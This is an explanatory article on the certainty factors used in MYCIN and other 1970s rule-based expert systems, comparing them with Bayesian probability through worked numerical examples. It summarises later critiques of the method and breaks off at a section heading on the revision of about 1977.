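# Certainty factors in early expert systems and why they were preferred to probability

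## Rule-based expert systems and the probability methods of the early 1970s

A certainty factor is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford University devised the method in the first half of the 1970s for MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Developers of other programs adopted it, and for some years it was the usual way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Most artificial intelligence researchers later returned to probability theory, which MYCIN's designers had tried first and then set aside.

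MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to solve hard problems in a narrow field as well as a specialist does, in a way that its users can follow and its builders can easily extend. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the Stanford group's book on the project, divides such a program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the field's facts and rules, and the inference engine applies them to the case at hand. The medical knowledge was therefore separate from the code that used it, and the physicians on the project could read and criticise that knowledge.

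### MYCIN's task and its rules

A physician treating a serious infection often has to choose a drug before the laboratory can identify the bacterium. Full identification usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and the patient may be too ill to wait. The laboratory can report some findings sooner: how the organism takes up a dye (the Gram stain), its shape under the microscope, and whether it grows with or without oxygen. These findings, together with the patient's history and condition, narrow down the possible bacteria.

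There was evidence that physicians needed help choosing antimicrobial drugs. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 consecutive admissions to a community hospital. Of these patients, 340 received antimicrobial drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

MYCIN made four decisions: whether the patient had a significant infection, which organisms were probably responsible, which drugs might work against them, and which drug or combination was best for the patient. In a sample consultation that van Melle reproduces in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism in a blood culture. After some fifty questions, the program listed four possible identities for the organism, including *E. coli*. It recommended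 one drug, gentamicin, to cover all four, so it did not have to determine which one was responsible.

MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored in rules of the form "if this evidence, then this hypothesis". Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical one, rule 037. It applies when an organism's identity is still uncertain and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and grows in the presence of oxygen. In that case, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The 0.8 is the rule's certainty factor, which a physician supplied. Rule 036 covers a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, and supports the identity *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.6. The evidence in a rule is always a set of conditions joined by "and". Where any one of several observations would be enough, there was usually a separate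 rule for each. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

### Reasoning backward from a goal

A program can apply rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the data and draws whatever conclusions follow. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks up the rules whose conclusions bear on it. It then tries to establish the conditions of those rules, which raises further questions.

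Every MYCIN consultation began with rule 092, which Shortliffe calls the goal rule. It recommended treatment if an organism required it, so MYCIN had to find out whether any organism did. Under rule 090, an organism required treatment if it was associated with significant disease. Five more rules helped to decide whether an organism was significant. One of them, rule 038, applied when the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could infer where a sample came from, so the program asked the physician.

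MYCIN applied its rules through two procedures that called each other. MONITOR checked the conditions of a rule one at a time. When it lacked a fact, it called FINDOUT, which tried every rule that might supply the fact and asked the user if the rules could not. For laboratory results, FINDOUT asked the user first, because it made no sense to infer what the physician could read off a report. When a condition failed, MYCIN dropped the rule and never asked the questions that its later conditions would have required.

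According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the Stanford book, the designers chose this arrangement to avoid having to make a computer understand free English or teach physicians a special input language. Because the program chose its own questions, it could manage with one-word answers. It could also explain why it was asking a question. A user who typed WHY saw the rule that MYCIN was trying to apply, and could type WHY again to follow the chain of rules up toward the goal.

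### Why the rules needed degrees of certainty

MYCIN's rule-based approach came from DENDRAL, a Stanford program that Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum had started in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL worked out the structure of unknown organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a compound into fragments. Its rules were categorical, meaning that each rule either applied or did not.

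The physicians who supplied MYCIN's first rules, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, hedged their conclusions, saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the Stanford group's retrospective chapter on this problem, offers the tentative explanation that biological systems are inherently more complex than artificial ones. It also notes that mass spectrometry has its own statistical side, which DENDRAL's builders largely ignored in favour of yes-or-no decisions, and that they nested the rules so that contradictory evidence never arose. The certainty of DENDRAL's rules was thus partly a modelling choice, which MYCIN's builders could not repeat because nobody found a comparable ordering for infectious disease.

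A program can stop once a rule settles a question, but an uncertain rule only lends support, which other rules may strengthen or weaken. MYCIN therefore had to try every rule that bore on a hypothesis and keep a running weight for each competing answer. As a result, experts no longer had to worry about the order of the rules and could contribute them one at a time. This modularity was one of the main attractions of rules.

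The builders originally planned to write the weights as probabilities between 0 and 1. Most medical diagnosis programs already combined such probabilities using a method based on Bayes' theorem.

### Bayes' theorem in its ordinary form and its odds form

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with fever, 100 have a bacterial infection of the blood. Let h be the hypothesis that a given patient has the infection. Before any examination, the probability of h is 100 in 1,000, or 0.10. This is the prior probability, P(h). Shaking chills, the evidence e₁, occur in 80% of the infected patients and 20% of the others. A raised white cell count, the evidence e₂, occurs in 60% of the infected patients and 20% of the others.

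| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 |
| With chills | 80 | 180 |
| With chills and a raised count | 48 | 36 |

A patient turns out to have chills. There are 260 such patients and 80 of them are infected, so the probability of infection rises to 80/260, or about 0.31. This is the posterior probability, P(h | e₁), read as "the probability of h given e₁". Bayes' theorem reaches it without counting heads:

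P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [P(e | h) × P(h) + P(e | not h) × P(not h)]

With the figures above, that is 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.08/0.26.

The same theorem has a second form that makes the effect of the evidence easier to see. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so a prior of 0.10 gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For chills it is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In these terms the theorem is a multiplication:

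posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 4/13, or 0.31. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The ratio measures the effect of the evidence separately from the prior probability, so a ratio of 4 can leave a hypothesis improbable, as here, or make it nearly certain if the prior was already high.

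The second sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3. Multiplying the current odds by 3 gives odds of 12 to 9 and a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57. This matches the table, where 48 of the 84 patients with both signs are infected. The multiplication works because the two signs are conditionally independent in these imaginary patients. Infected patients with chills are no more likely than other infected patients to have a raised count (48 of 80, or 60%, have one), and the same is true among the uninfected (36 of 180, or 20%). Once we know whether a patient is infected, one sign gives no information about the other. The two signs still tend to occur together in the whole group of 1,000, but only because both are more common in infected patients.

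If the condition doesn't hold, multiplying the ratios can give a badly wrong probability. Suppose a form lists "chills" and "shivering" as two signs when they are two names for the same observation. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, and multiplying both gives odds of 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64. The correct probability is still 0.31, because the second entry adds no information.

### Simple Bayes and the diagnosis programs

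A diagnosis program has to compare many diseases using many signs. Without simplifying assumptions, this requires more data than anyone could collect. Twenty yes-or-no signs can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, and a complete description of a single disease needs a probability for all but one of them. Simple Bayes, which critics called "idiot Bayes", reduces this to twenty probabilities per disease by making two assumptions. It assumes that the listed diseases are exclusive and exhaustive, so that every patient has exactly one of them, and that the signs are conditionally independent given each disease. The program then multiplies the prior probability of each disease by the probability of each observed finding in that disease, and scales the results to add up to 1.

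In 1961, Warner, Toronto and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to congenital heart disease in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, using statistics on how often clinical signs, symptoms and electrocardiogram findings occurred in patients with each condition. Toronto, Veasy and Warner described it as the first explicit use of probability theory in diagnosis in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, and compared the program's accuracy with that of three physicians. By 1964 the group reported accuracy equal to that of an experienced specialist. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) also dealt with exceptions to the method's assumptions, such as symptoms that exclude one another and so cannot be conditionally independent.

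Anthony Gorry, then at MIT, added a way to choose what to ask. The program in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) compared the risk of diagnosing at once with the cost of another test and the value of what the test might reveal. It revised its probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each result, and Gorry tried it on congenital heart disease and bone tumours. An earlier working paper by Gorry (1967) described an inference method that could also take account of relations among the signs. Bayesian programs of the 1960s therefore did not all have to assume conditional independence, though every relation they included required more data.

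The most thorough test came from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. During 1971 they ran it alongside the ordinary clinical team on 304 emergency patients, withholding its output from the clinicians to avoid influencing them. The program's leading diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. It chose among seven categories, including pain with no specific cause. This list was not exhaustive, and the program could not correctly diagnose the eight patients whose conditions were outside it, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst.

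The Leeds program's probabilities came from records of real patients. When the team replaced them with clinicians' own estimates, the program did significantly worse, according to Hasman's later commentary on the work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. De Dombal's group concluded that large surveys were still necessary. Moving the program to other hospitals also took work, because different referral habits could change the prior probabilities and physicians elsewhere understood some of the terms differently. Attempts to extend it beyond acute abdominal pain did not succeed.

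The approach nevertheless spread to other centres. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) reported a trial with 16,737 patients at eight centres in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. Diagnostic accuracy rose from about 45% before the program was introduced to about 65% with it in use. Some of that gain may have come from the structured form on which doctors recorded their findings, since Hasman notes that the form alone seemed to improve their performance.

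MYCIN's builders thus had a proven method available, but its successes came from small, closed lists of diseases and data gathered for the purpose. MYCIN's knowledge came from physicians, who stated it one rule at a time while discussing difficult cases, and the conclusion of one rule often served as evidence for another. One of Shortliffe's examples gives a certainty factor of 0.7 to the hypothesis that an organism is a streptococcus if it is gram-positive and round and grows in chains. A second rule, written separately, might support the same hypothesis from other evidence, and a third might count against it. The program had to combine these numbers into one, although no expert had said how the pieces of evidence were related.

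## How a certainty factor was defined

MYCIN's designers had to decide what the numbers on their rules measured before they could say how to combine them. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Buchanan and two members of Shortliffe's thesis committee, Patrick Suppes and Byron Brown, encouraged Shortliffe to give the numbers a formal meaning rather than treat them as arbitrary weights and adjust them until the program gave good advice. Suppes also pressed him to relate them to ordinary probability. Shortliffe spent many months reading statistics and the philosophy of science, especially confirmation theory, the study of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. He and Buchanan published the resulting definition in 1975 in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*.

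### Measures of belief and disbelief

The definition compares the probability of a hypothesis h before and after a piece of evidence e. When e makes h more probable, the measure of belief is

MB(h, e) = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

and the measure of disbelief is zero. When e makes h less probable, the measure of disbelief is

MD(h, e) = [P(h) − P(h | e)] / P(h)

and the measure of belief is zero. The certainty factor is the difference between them:

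CF(h, e) = MB(h, e) − MD(h, e)

Both measures are proportions. If a physician gives h a probability of P(h), their disbelief in h is 1 − P(h), and MB is the proportion of that disbelief that the evidence removes. In the imaginary group of 1,000 fever patients, the prior probability of a blood infection is 0.10, so the disbelief is 0.90. Shaking chills raise the probability to 0.31, which lowers the disbelief by 0.21 to 0.69. That reduction is 23% of the original 0.90, so MB is 0.23 and the certainty factor is +0.23.

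MD is the share of existing belief that the evidence removes. Of the 1,000 patients, 740 have no chills, and 20 of these are infected, so the absence of chills lowers the probability of infection from 0.10 to 0.027. This fall of 0.073 is 73% of the original 0.10, which gives an MD of 0.73 and a certainty factor of −0.73. The absence of chills has a certainty factor much larger in magnitude than their presence does, although it changes the probability by only 7 percentage points, compared with 21. This is because the definition divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction, which from a starting probability of 0.10 is 0.90 for a rise and 0.10 for a fall.

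A certainty factor is the measure of belief (MB) minus the measure of disbelief (MD). A value of +1 means that everyone with the evidence has the condition, −1 means that no one does, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. With a single piece of evidence, at least one of the two measures is always zero, so the subtraction only determines the sign. It was meant for cases where several rules bore on one hypothesis, some for it and some against.

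J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, expressed the two measures in another way. As Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, pointed out, they correspond to simple ratios:

1 − MB(h, e) = P(e | not h) / P(e)

1 − MD(h, e) = P(e | h) / P(e)

The left side of the first equation is the share of disbelief that remains after the evidence, P(not h | e) / P(not h). By Bayes' theorem, this equals the ratio on the right. Chills occur in 20% of uninfected patients and 26% of all patients, so the ratio is 0.20/0.26, or 0.77, which again gives an MB of 0.23.

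This form makes it easier to see that a certainty factor depends on the prior probability. The 26% in the denominator depends on how many of the patients are infected. If half of them were infected, 50% of all the patients would have chills, and MB would be 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60, although the likelihood ratio of chills is 4 in both groups. A physician who attached a fixed certainty factor to a rule was therefore fixing a number that, by definition, should vary between groups of patients.

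The formula still has defenders outside artificial intelligence as a measure of how much one piece of evidence changes belief. In *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) argued for the same quantity, which they called Z.

### Three consequences of the definition

If evidence supports a hypothesis, it counts against the negation of that hypothesis to exactly the same degree:

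CF(h, e) + CF(not h, e) = 0

If e raises the probability of h, it lowers the probability of "not h" by the same amount. The measure of disbelief in "not h" is this amount divided by the prior probability of "not h", which is 1 − P(h), so it equals the measure of belief in h. In the fever example, chills have a certainty factor of 0.23 for infection and −0.23 for its absence, which add up to 0, whereas the posterior probabilities, 0.31 and 0.69, add up to 1. The designers wanted this property because one of their experts had refused to count partial support for a conclusion as weaker support for its opposite.

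The other two consequences follow from rearranging the formula for supporting evidence:

P(h | e) = CF(h, e) + P(h) × [1 − CF(h, e)]

The posterior probability exceeds the certainty factor by the last term, which is never larger than the prior. If the prior is very small, the certainty factor and the posterior are therefore nearly equal. A hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.70 has a certainty factor of 0.697, compared with only 0.40 if it rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The approximation does not work for evidence against a hypothesis, because the certainty factor is then negative and a probability cannot be.

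Shortliffe and Buchanan emphasized this near-equality because they had noticed that experts were often willing to state conditional probabilities. They similarly defended leaving prior probabilities out of the rules by arguing that when many hypotheses compete and nothing else is known, each has a small prior. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this assumption reasonable for the identity of an organism, MYCIN's main diagnostic question. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an organism was significant, and one of the two answers to such a question must have a prior of at least 0.5. Suppose a physician starts with a probability of 0.5 and then learns something irrelevant. The posterior is still 0.5, but the certainty factor should be zero. An expert who reported the posterior as the certainty factor would be giving substantial weight to irrelevant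 evidence.

The rearranged formula also limits the certainty factors of competing hypotheses. A posterior probability is never lower than the certainty factor of the evidence supporting it. The posteriors of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so their certainty factors cannot either if the same evidence supports them all. A physician might think that a laboratory finding supports one identity for an organism with a factor of 0.7 and another with 0.4. The posteriors would then have to total at least 1.1, so at least one of the factors is too high.

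MYCIN's rules did not always stay within this limit. In an internal memo of January 1976, Shortliffe wrote, "We often find that this rule is broken." When the two conclusions were in separate rules, an expert could examine either rule without seeing anything wrong. Because the limit applied to the set of rules as a whole, it made the rules less modular.

### Change in belief and level of belief

A large certainty factor does not have to mean a high probability. Heckerman's later survey, *The Certainty-Factor Model* (online 2016), stresses that the number represents a change in belief and, unlike a probability, gives no absolute degree of belief. MYCIN nevertheless used certainty factors to rank hypotheses, and Adams showed with an example how this could go wrong. The same evidence supports two diseases:

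| | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disease | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.50 |
| Second disease | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |

The first disease is more probable both before and after the evidence, but the second has the higher certainty factor because the evidence removes three quarters of the disbelief in it and only half of the disbelief in the first. A program that ranks by certainty factor would put the less probable disease at the top.

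Adams's two diseases must be able to occur in the same patient, since their posterior probabilities add up to 1.7. But certainty factors can also reverse the ranking of mutually exclusive hypotheses. If one hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and another from 0.10 to 0.40, their certainty factors are 0.10 and 0.33, so the less probable hypothesis has the higher certainty factor. Adams noted that the problem would disappear if all the priors were equal, because the hypothesis with the higher posterior would then always have the higher certainty factor. MYCIN's builders accepted the criticism but thought it did little harm in their program, which selected a group of leading organisms and looked for drugs to cover them. They conceded that the method would be questionable if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

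David Heckerman, then at Stanford, found another difficulty with the 1975 definition. If it is used to revise a probability step by step, the result depends on the order in which the physician enters the evidence. His *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986, online 2013) gives the example of a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence, one with a certainty factor of 0.7 and one with −0.5. If the supporting evidence comes first, it removes 70% of the disbelief and raises the probability to 0.82, which the opposing evidence then halves to 0.41. In the reverse order, the opposing evidence lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, and the supporting evidence raises it to 0.76.

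The discrepancy arises because the formula divides a rise in probability by the probability's distance from 1 and a fall by its distance from 0, and both distances change after each step. Shortliffe and Buchanan had required that the order of the evidence should not matter. They could not derive exact combining rules from their definition, so they proposed approximate ones that met this requirement and several others. Heckerman kept the requirements and replaced the definition with one based on the likelihood ratio.

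### Whether MYCIN's experts were giving updates

In *The Inconsistent Use of Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985), Eric Horvitz and Heckerman argued that developers of expert systems had been asking experts for levels of belief and then treating the answers as changes in belief. An early version of the paper, *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (posted online in 2014), sets out the reasoning.

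Horvitz and Heckerman use the term "belief update" for a number that describes the effect of new evidence and can be combined with other such numbers. MYCIN treated certainty factors as belief updates, since it combined the factors of two rules into one. It also assumed that a rule's factor stayed the same regardless of what was already known about the hypothesis. Horvitz and Heckerman call an update with this property "modular".

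A likelihood ratio can be modular. In the fever example, the ratio for chills is 4 whether or not the physician already has the white cell count, but the posterior probability depends on that count. Chills raise the probability of infection to 0.31 if the physician knows nothing else, and to 0.57 if a raised white cell count has already brought it to 0.25. If the posterior after chills had to be the same in both cases, the white cell count could have no bearing on infection. Horvitz and Heckerman show that if this requirement holds for every piece of evidence, no evidence can change belief in anything.

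They thought the near-equality of certainty factors and posterior probabilities at small priors had encouraged the confusion. They illustrate the problem with a hypothesis whose prior is 0.01 and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. The posterior is 0.50 and the certainty factor is also about 0.50, so an expert could supply either one with no practical difference. But the probability is no longer small. A second, conditionally independent sign with the same ratio would raise it to 0.99, and by the 1975 definition the certainty factor for that step would be 0.98. The approximation that justified asking for a posterior can therefore fail after one strong piece of evidence, even for organism identities.

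Horvitz and Heckerman found the same confusion in INTERNIST-1, an expert system for diagnosis in internal medicine. Its builders asked physicians to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding suggested each disease, and called this rating the evoking strength. A rating of 1 meant that the disease was a rare or unusual cause of the finding, 3 that it was the most common cause but not an overwhelming one, and 5 that the finding pointed to that disease alone. The builders compared these ratings to posterior probabilities, but the program added them up as part of each disease's score, as if they were separate contributions to belief.

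Addition would have been correct for the logarithms of likelihood ratios, because adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the ratios. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed this logarithmic measure in 1878 and called it "weight of evidence", since the values add up like weights on a scale. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good were among those who later rediscovered the idea, but textbooks on probability often dealt only with levels of belief.

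Horvitz and Heckerman also suggest, more tentatively, that the confusion came from philosophy. Rudolf Carnap had used "degree of confirmation" both for the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence and for how much the evidence raised its probability. Karl Popper objected, and Carnap apologised for the inconsistency in the second edition of his book. Shortliffe had read widely in this literature, so the suggestion is plausible, though his written definition clearly described a change. The evidence that MYCIN's experts supplied levels of belief rather than changes is weaker. For this, Horvitz and Heckerman cite a personal communication from Lawrence Fagan, who had worked on the project.

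### What the experts' numbers contained

MYCIN's builders asked experts "on a scale of 1 to 10, how much certainty" they attached to a conclusion and divided the answer by ten, rather than asking for a prior and a posterior probability and calculating a certainty factor from them. Read literally, their question is about the level of belief. Heckerman reports two other phrasings from the early years of the project: "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" and "How strongly does E confirm H?" The first is also about the level of belief, but the second, on its most natural reading, is about a change in belief. Experts who heard different questions could give different numbers for the same medical knowledge.

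A simple scale had a practical advantage. Adams pointed out that most physicians were not used to thinking about diseases in terms of probability ratios. They would more willingly say whether a finding counted for or against a disease, and then rate how strongly on a scale of 1 to 10. But such a rating measures belief or disbelief only if the physician has removed the effect of the prior probability, and the question included no instruction to do so.

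Apart from rules that reached their conclusions with certainty, the most common certainty factors in MYCIN were 0.8 and 0.2, and relatively few were negative. The builders suspected that experts chose 0.8 because it felt less binding than 0.9, and that negative factors were rare because people tend to state evidence in positive form. They attributed the frequent use of 0.2 to MYCIN's threshold. The program ignored any conclusion with a certainty factor below about 0.2, so this was the lowest value at which a single rule could have much effect.

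The threshold caused an argument in 1976, when the physician Victor Yu was writing MYCIN's rules for meningitis. These rules relied on many weak clinical signs, and Yu gave some of them factors of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 so that several together could pass the threshold. At first he adjusted the factors to suit the threshold and the way the program combined them. Once he had settled on a scale, he used it to assign factors and no longer changed them when he disliked the program's results. William Clancey, then a student on the project, asked how evidence too weak to yield a conclusion could be definite enough to sort into three grades.

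Another member of the group, Jan Aikins, worried that giving the numbers precise meanings would invite disagreement from specialists at other hospitals. Yu thought such disagreement would be useful, because the program's advice affected human lives and outsiders needed a standard for criticising the rules. He also expected fixed reference points to make it easier for a physician in Boston to add a rule. His scale made the meningitis rules more consistent with one another, but its numbers depended partly on how MYCIN worked, whereas the 1975 definition uses only the probability of the hypothesis before and after the evidence.

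Some certainty factors had a statistical basis. The rules relating a patient's age to the likely cause of meningitis, for example, drew on published studies of how often each cause occurred. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, however, most of the numbers mixed probability with the costs and benefits of treatment. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, so the builders gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it when choosing drugs.

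A physician may reasonably treat an improbable infection if missing it could kill the patient. But the danger of an infection does not make it more probable, and the definition of a certainty factor has no term for danger. If one number combined probability and danger, someone reading the rule could not tell whether *Pseudomonas* was common in burned patients or merely dangerous, and someone revising the rule after a better antibiotic became available could not change one part separately.

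The numbers also reflected doubts about the rules themselves, or how "flaky" a rule was, as the builders put it. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability of the conclusion by a modest and well-known amount, or that the expert was only 20% sure a connection existed. An expert who was 90% sure that a connection had a strength of 0.5 could not record both numbers.

Shortliffe considered changing the method. In a memo of January 1976, he described five alternatives and favoured one that would have combined the certainty factors on the rules with prior probabilities for the hypotheses. The group never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask an expert for only one number per rule, even though a method that needed two or more would have been sounder.

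## How certainty factors were combined

During a consultation, several rules might bear on one hypothesis, a rule's conditions might themselves be uncertain, and one rule's conclusion might be the evidence for another. MYCIN needed a way to calculate a certainty factor in each of these situations. In their 1975 paper, Shortliffe and Buchanan listed requirements for the formulas before proposing any.

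Belief had to rise toward 1 as supporting evidence accumulated, but could reach 1 only if a piece of evidence proved the hypothesis. Disbelief had to follow the same rule for opposing evidence. With evidence on both sides, the certainty factor had to lie between the values that the supporting and opposing evidence would each give alone.

If one finding proved a hypothesis, the program disregarded any weaker evidence against it. If another finding disproved the same hypothesis, the data were contradictory and the certainty factor was undefined. Shortliffe explains that when one identity for an organism reached +1, all the others effectively fell to −1, because an organism has only one identity. A patient can have several drug allergies, so more than one could be certain at once.

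The order of the evidence was not supposed to affect the result, and neither was missing information. MYCIN tried the rules for a question in an arbitrary order, which usually reflected when the group had added them, so a result that depended on the order would have had no medical meaning. If the physician could not supply a fact that a rule needed, the program ignored the rule.

### Several rules for one hypothesis

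Suppose that three rules bear on the hypothesis that an organism is a streptococcus. Two support it, with certainty factors of 0.3 and 0.2, and one opposes it, with a factor of −0.1. The 1975 method combined the supporting rules first. If two rules have measures of belief x and y, their parallel combination is

combined MB = x + y(1 − x)

The first rule removes 30% of the disbelief in the hypothesis and leaves 70%. The second removes 20% of that 70%, or 0.14, which raises the measure of belief to 0.44. Taking the rules in the opposite order gives 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, which is also 0.44. For any number of supporting rules, the remaining disbelief is the product of the shares that each rule leaves, which here is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. As required, the product reaches zero only if one of the rules has a factor of 1.

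The same formula combined the measures of disbelief. Only one rule here opposes the hypothesis, so MD is 0.1 and the certainty factor is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34.

For every hypothesis, MYCIN stored a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD), and it kept the two separate until all the evidence was in. Subtracting opposing evidence earlier would have made the result depend on the order of the rules. Suppose two rules support a hypothesis with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third opposes it with a strength of 0.1. Combining the supporting rules first gives 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44, and subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.34. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.3 first leaves 0.2, and adding the second supporting rule then gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36.

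Under the formula, a rule removes the same share of the remaining disbelief regardless of what other rules have contributed. Heckerman traces this to an assumption of conditional independence.

The order of a few rules could still matter despite these precautions. One expert told the group that he would ask about a particular kind of skin lesion only if he already suspected *Pseudomonas*, but that finding the lesion would strengthen his suspicion. The resulting rule 040 had the possibility of *Pseudomonas* among its conditions and *Pseudomonas* as its conclusion. MYCIN tried such rules only after all the others. Shortliffe acknowledged that if two of them applied to the same question, their order could still change the result.

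### Uncertain conditions and chains of rules

A fourth rule, given earlier, supports the streptococcus hypothesis with a factor of 0.7 if the organism is gram-positive, is round and grows in chains. The physician may be sure of the first two conditions but not of the third. MYCIN let users attach a whole number from −10 to 10 to an answer. It divided this number by ten, and it treated an answer without a number as certain. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a user who is asked whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs rates clumps at 6, chains at 3 and pairs at −8. Without this option, the user might have answered "unknown", which would have given the program much less information. Whole numbers were easy to enter and discouraged users from comparing their ratings with probabilities.

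Suppose the physician is certain of the organism's stain and shape but rates growth in chains at 6. MYCIN took the smallest certainty factor among conditions joined by "and", so the combined evidence has a factor of 0.6. The designers reasoned that belief in a set of conditions that must all hold is only as strong as belief in the least certain one. For conditions joined by "or", MYCIN took the largest factor.

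The program then multiplied the factor for the evidence by the factor on the rule:

contribution of the rule = CF of the rule × max(0, CF of the evidence)

The streptococcus rule therefore contributes 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Combining this with the three earlier rules raises MB from 0.44 to 0.44 + 0.42 × 0.56, or about 0.68. Subtracting the opposing 0.1 gives a certainty factor of about 0.58.

The same multiplication is used in serial combination, where one rule's conclusion is the evidence for another. MYCIN stored inferred values in the same form as the physician's answers, so a 0.6 from either source had the same effect in a rule.

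The term max(0, CF of the evidence) means that a rule contributes nothing if its evidence is more likely false than true. If the organism clearly does not grow in chains, for example, the program does not count that as evidence against streptococcus. The presence and absence of a sign can have very different factors, as chills did in the fever example, so a negative finding needed its own rule. Early MYCIN rules could include an "else" clause for this purpose, but the group later removed the feature because the experts seldom used it.

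Linda van der Gaag's *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems* (1989) restates the four functions more formally and applies them to a small network in which letters stand for facts. The user is certain of *d* and assigns factors of 0.9 to *f*, 0.5 to *a* and 0.4 to *c*.

| Rule | Factor on the rule | Factor for the evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| If d and f, then b | 0.8 | smaller of 1.0 and 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.72 for b |
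| If b and c, then h | 0.5 | smaller of 0.72 and 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.20 for h |
| If a, then h | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 for h |

Parallel combination of the two contributions to h gives 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65, or 0.48.

The example also shows a weakness of taking the minimum, which is that only the least certain condition affects the result. The program needs a rule and two answers to establish b at 0.72, but any value from 0.4 to 1 would have given the same result for h, because c is the weaker condition. Similarly, if the physician had been only 0.6 certain of the streptococcus's stain and shape as well, the rule would still have contributed 0.42, even though all three conditions would then have been doubtful instead of one.

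### Choosing which organisms to treat

Once MYCIN had tried all the relevant rules, it had a list of possible identities for each organism, ranked by certainty factor. Under the 1975 method, it added up the factors of all the identities that had some support. It then selected identities from the top of the list down until their factors accounted for 0.9 of the total.

A consultation that van Melle reproduces contains a list of this kind:

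| Identity | Certainty factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| *Bacteroides* | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 0.40 | 1.84 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.22 | 2.06 |
| *Enterobacter* | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| *Proteus* (other than *mirabilis*) | 0.19 | 2.46 |
| *Serratia* | 0.03 | 2.49 |

*Salmonella* came last and was too weak to affect the choice. Nine tenths of 2.49 is 2.24, so the program would select the first five organisms. *Enterobacter* would be among them even though its factor is less than a third of *E. coli*'s.

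By 1979 the program was cutting the list at the largest gap between neighbouring factors. In this list, that is the drop from 0.70 to 0.40, so the later method would select only *E. coli* and *Bacteroides*. The certainty factors did not determine how many organisms to treat, so the designers had to add a separate rule for that.

The total of 2.49 also far exceeds the limit of 1 for competing identities. Parallel combination can break this limit even if every rule respects it. Suppose a finding supports each of two identities with a factor of 0.5, and a second finding does the same. The factors for each finding add up to 1, which is allowed, but the combined factor for each identity is 0.75, and the total is 1.5. The program combined the evidence for each hypothesis separately and had no step to make the results consistent. It could rank the organisms in van Melle's list, but their factors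 could not all have the meaning the 1975 definition gave them.

### The revision of about 1977

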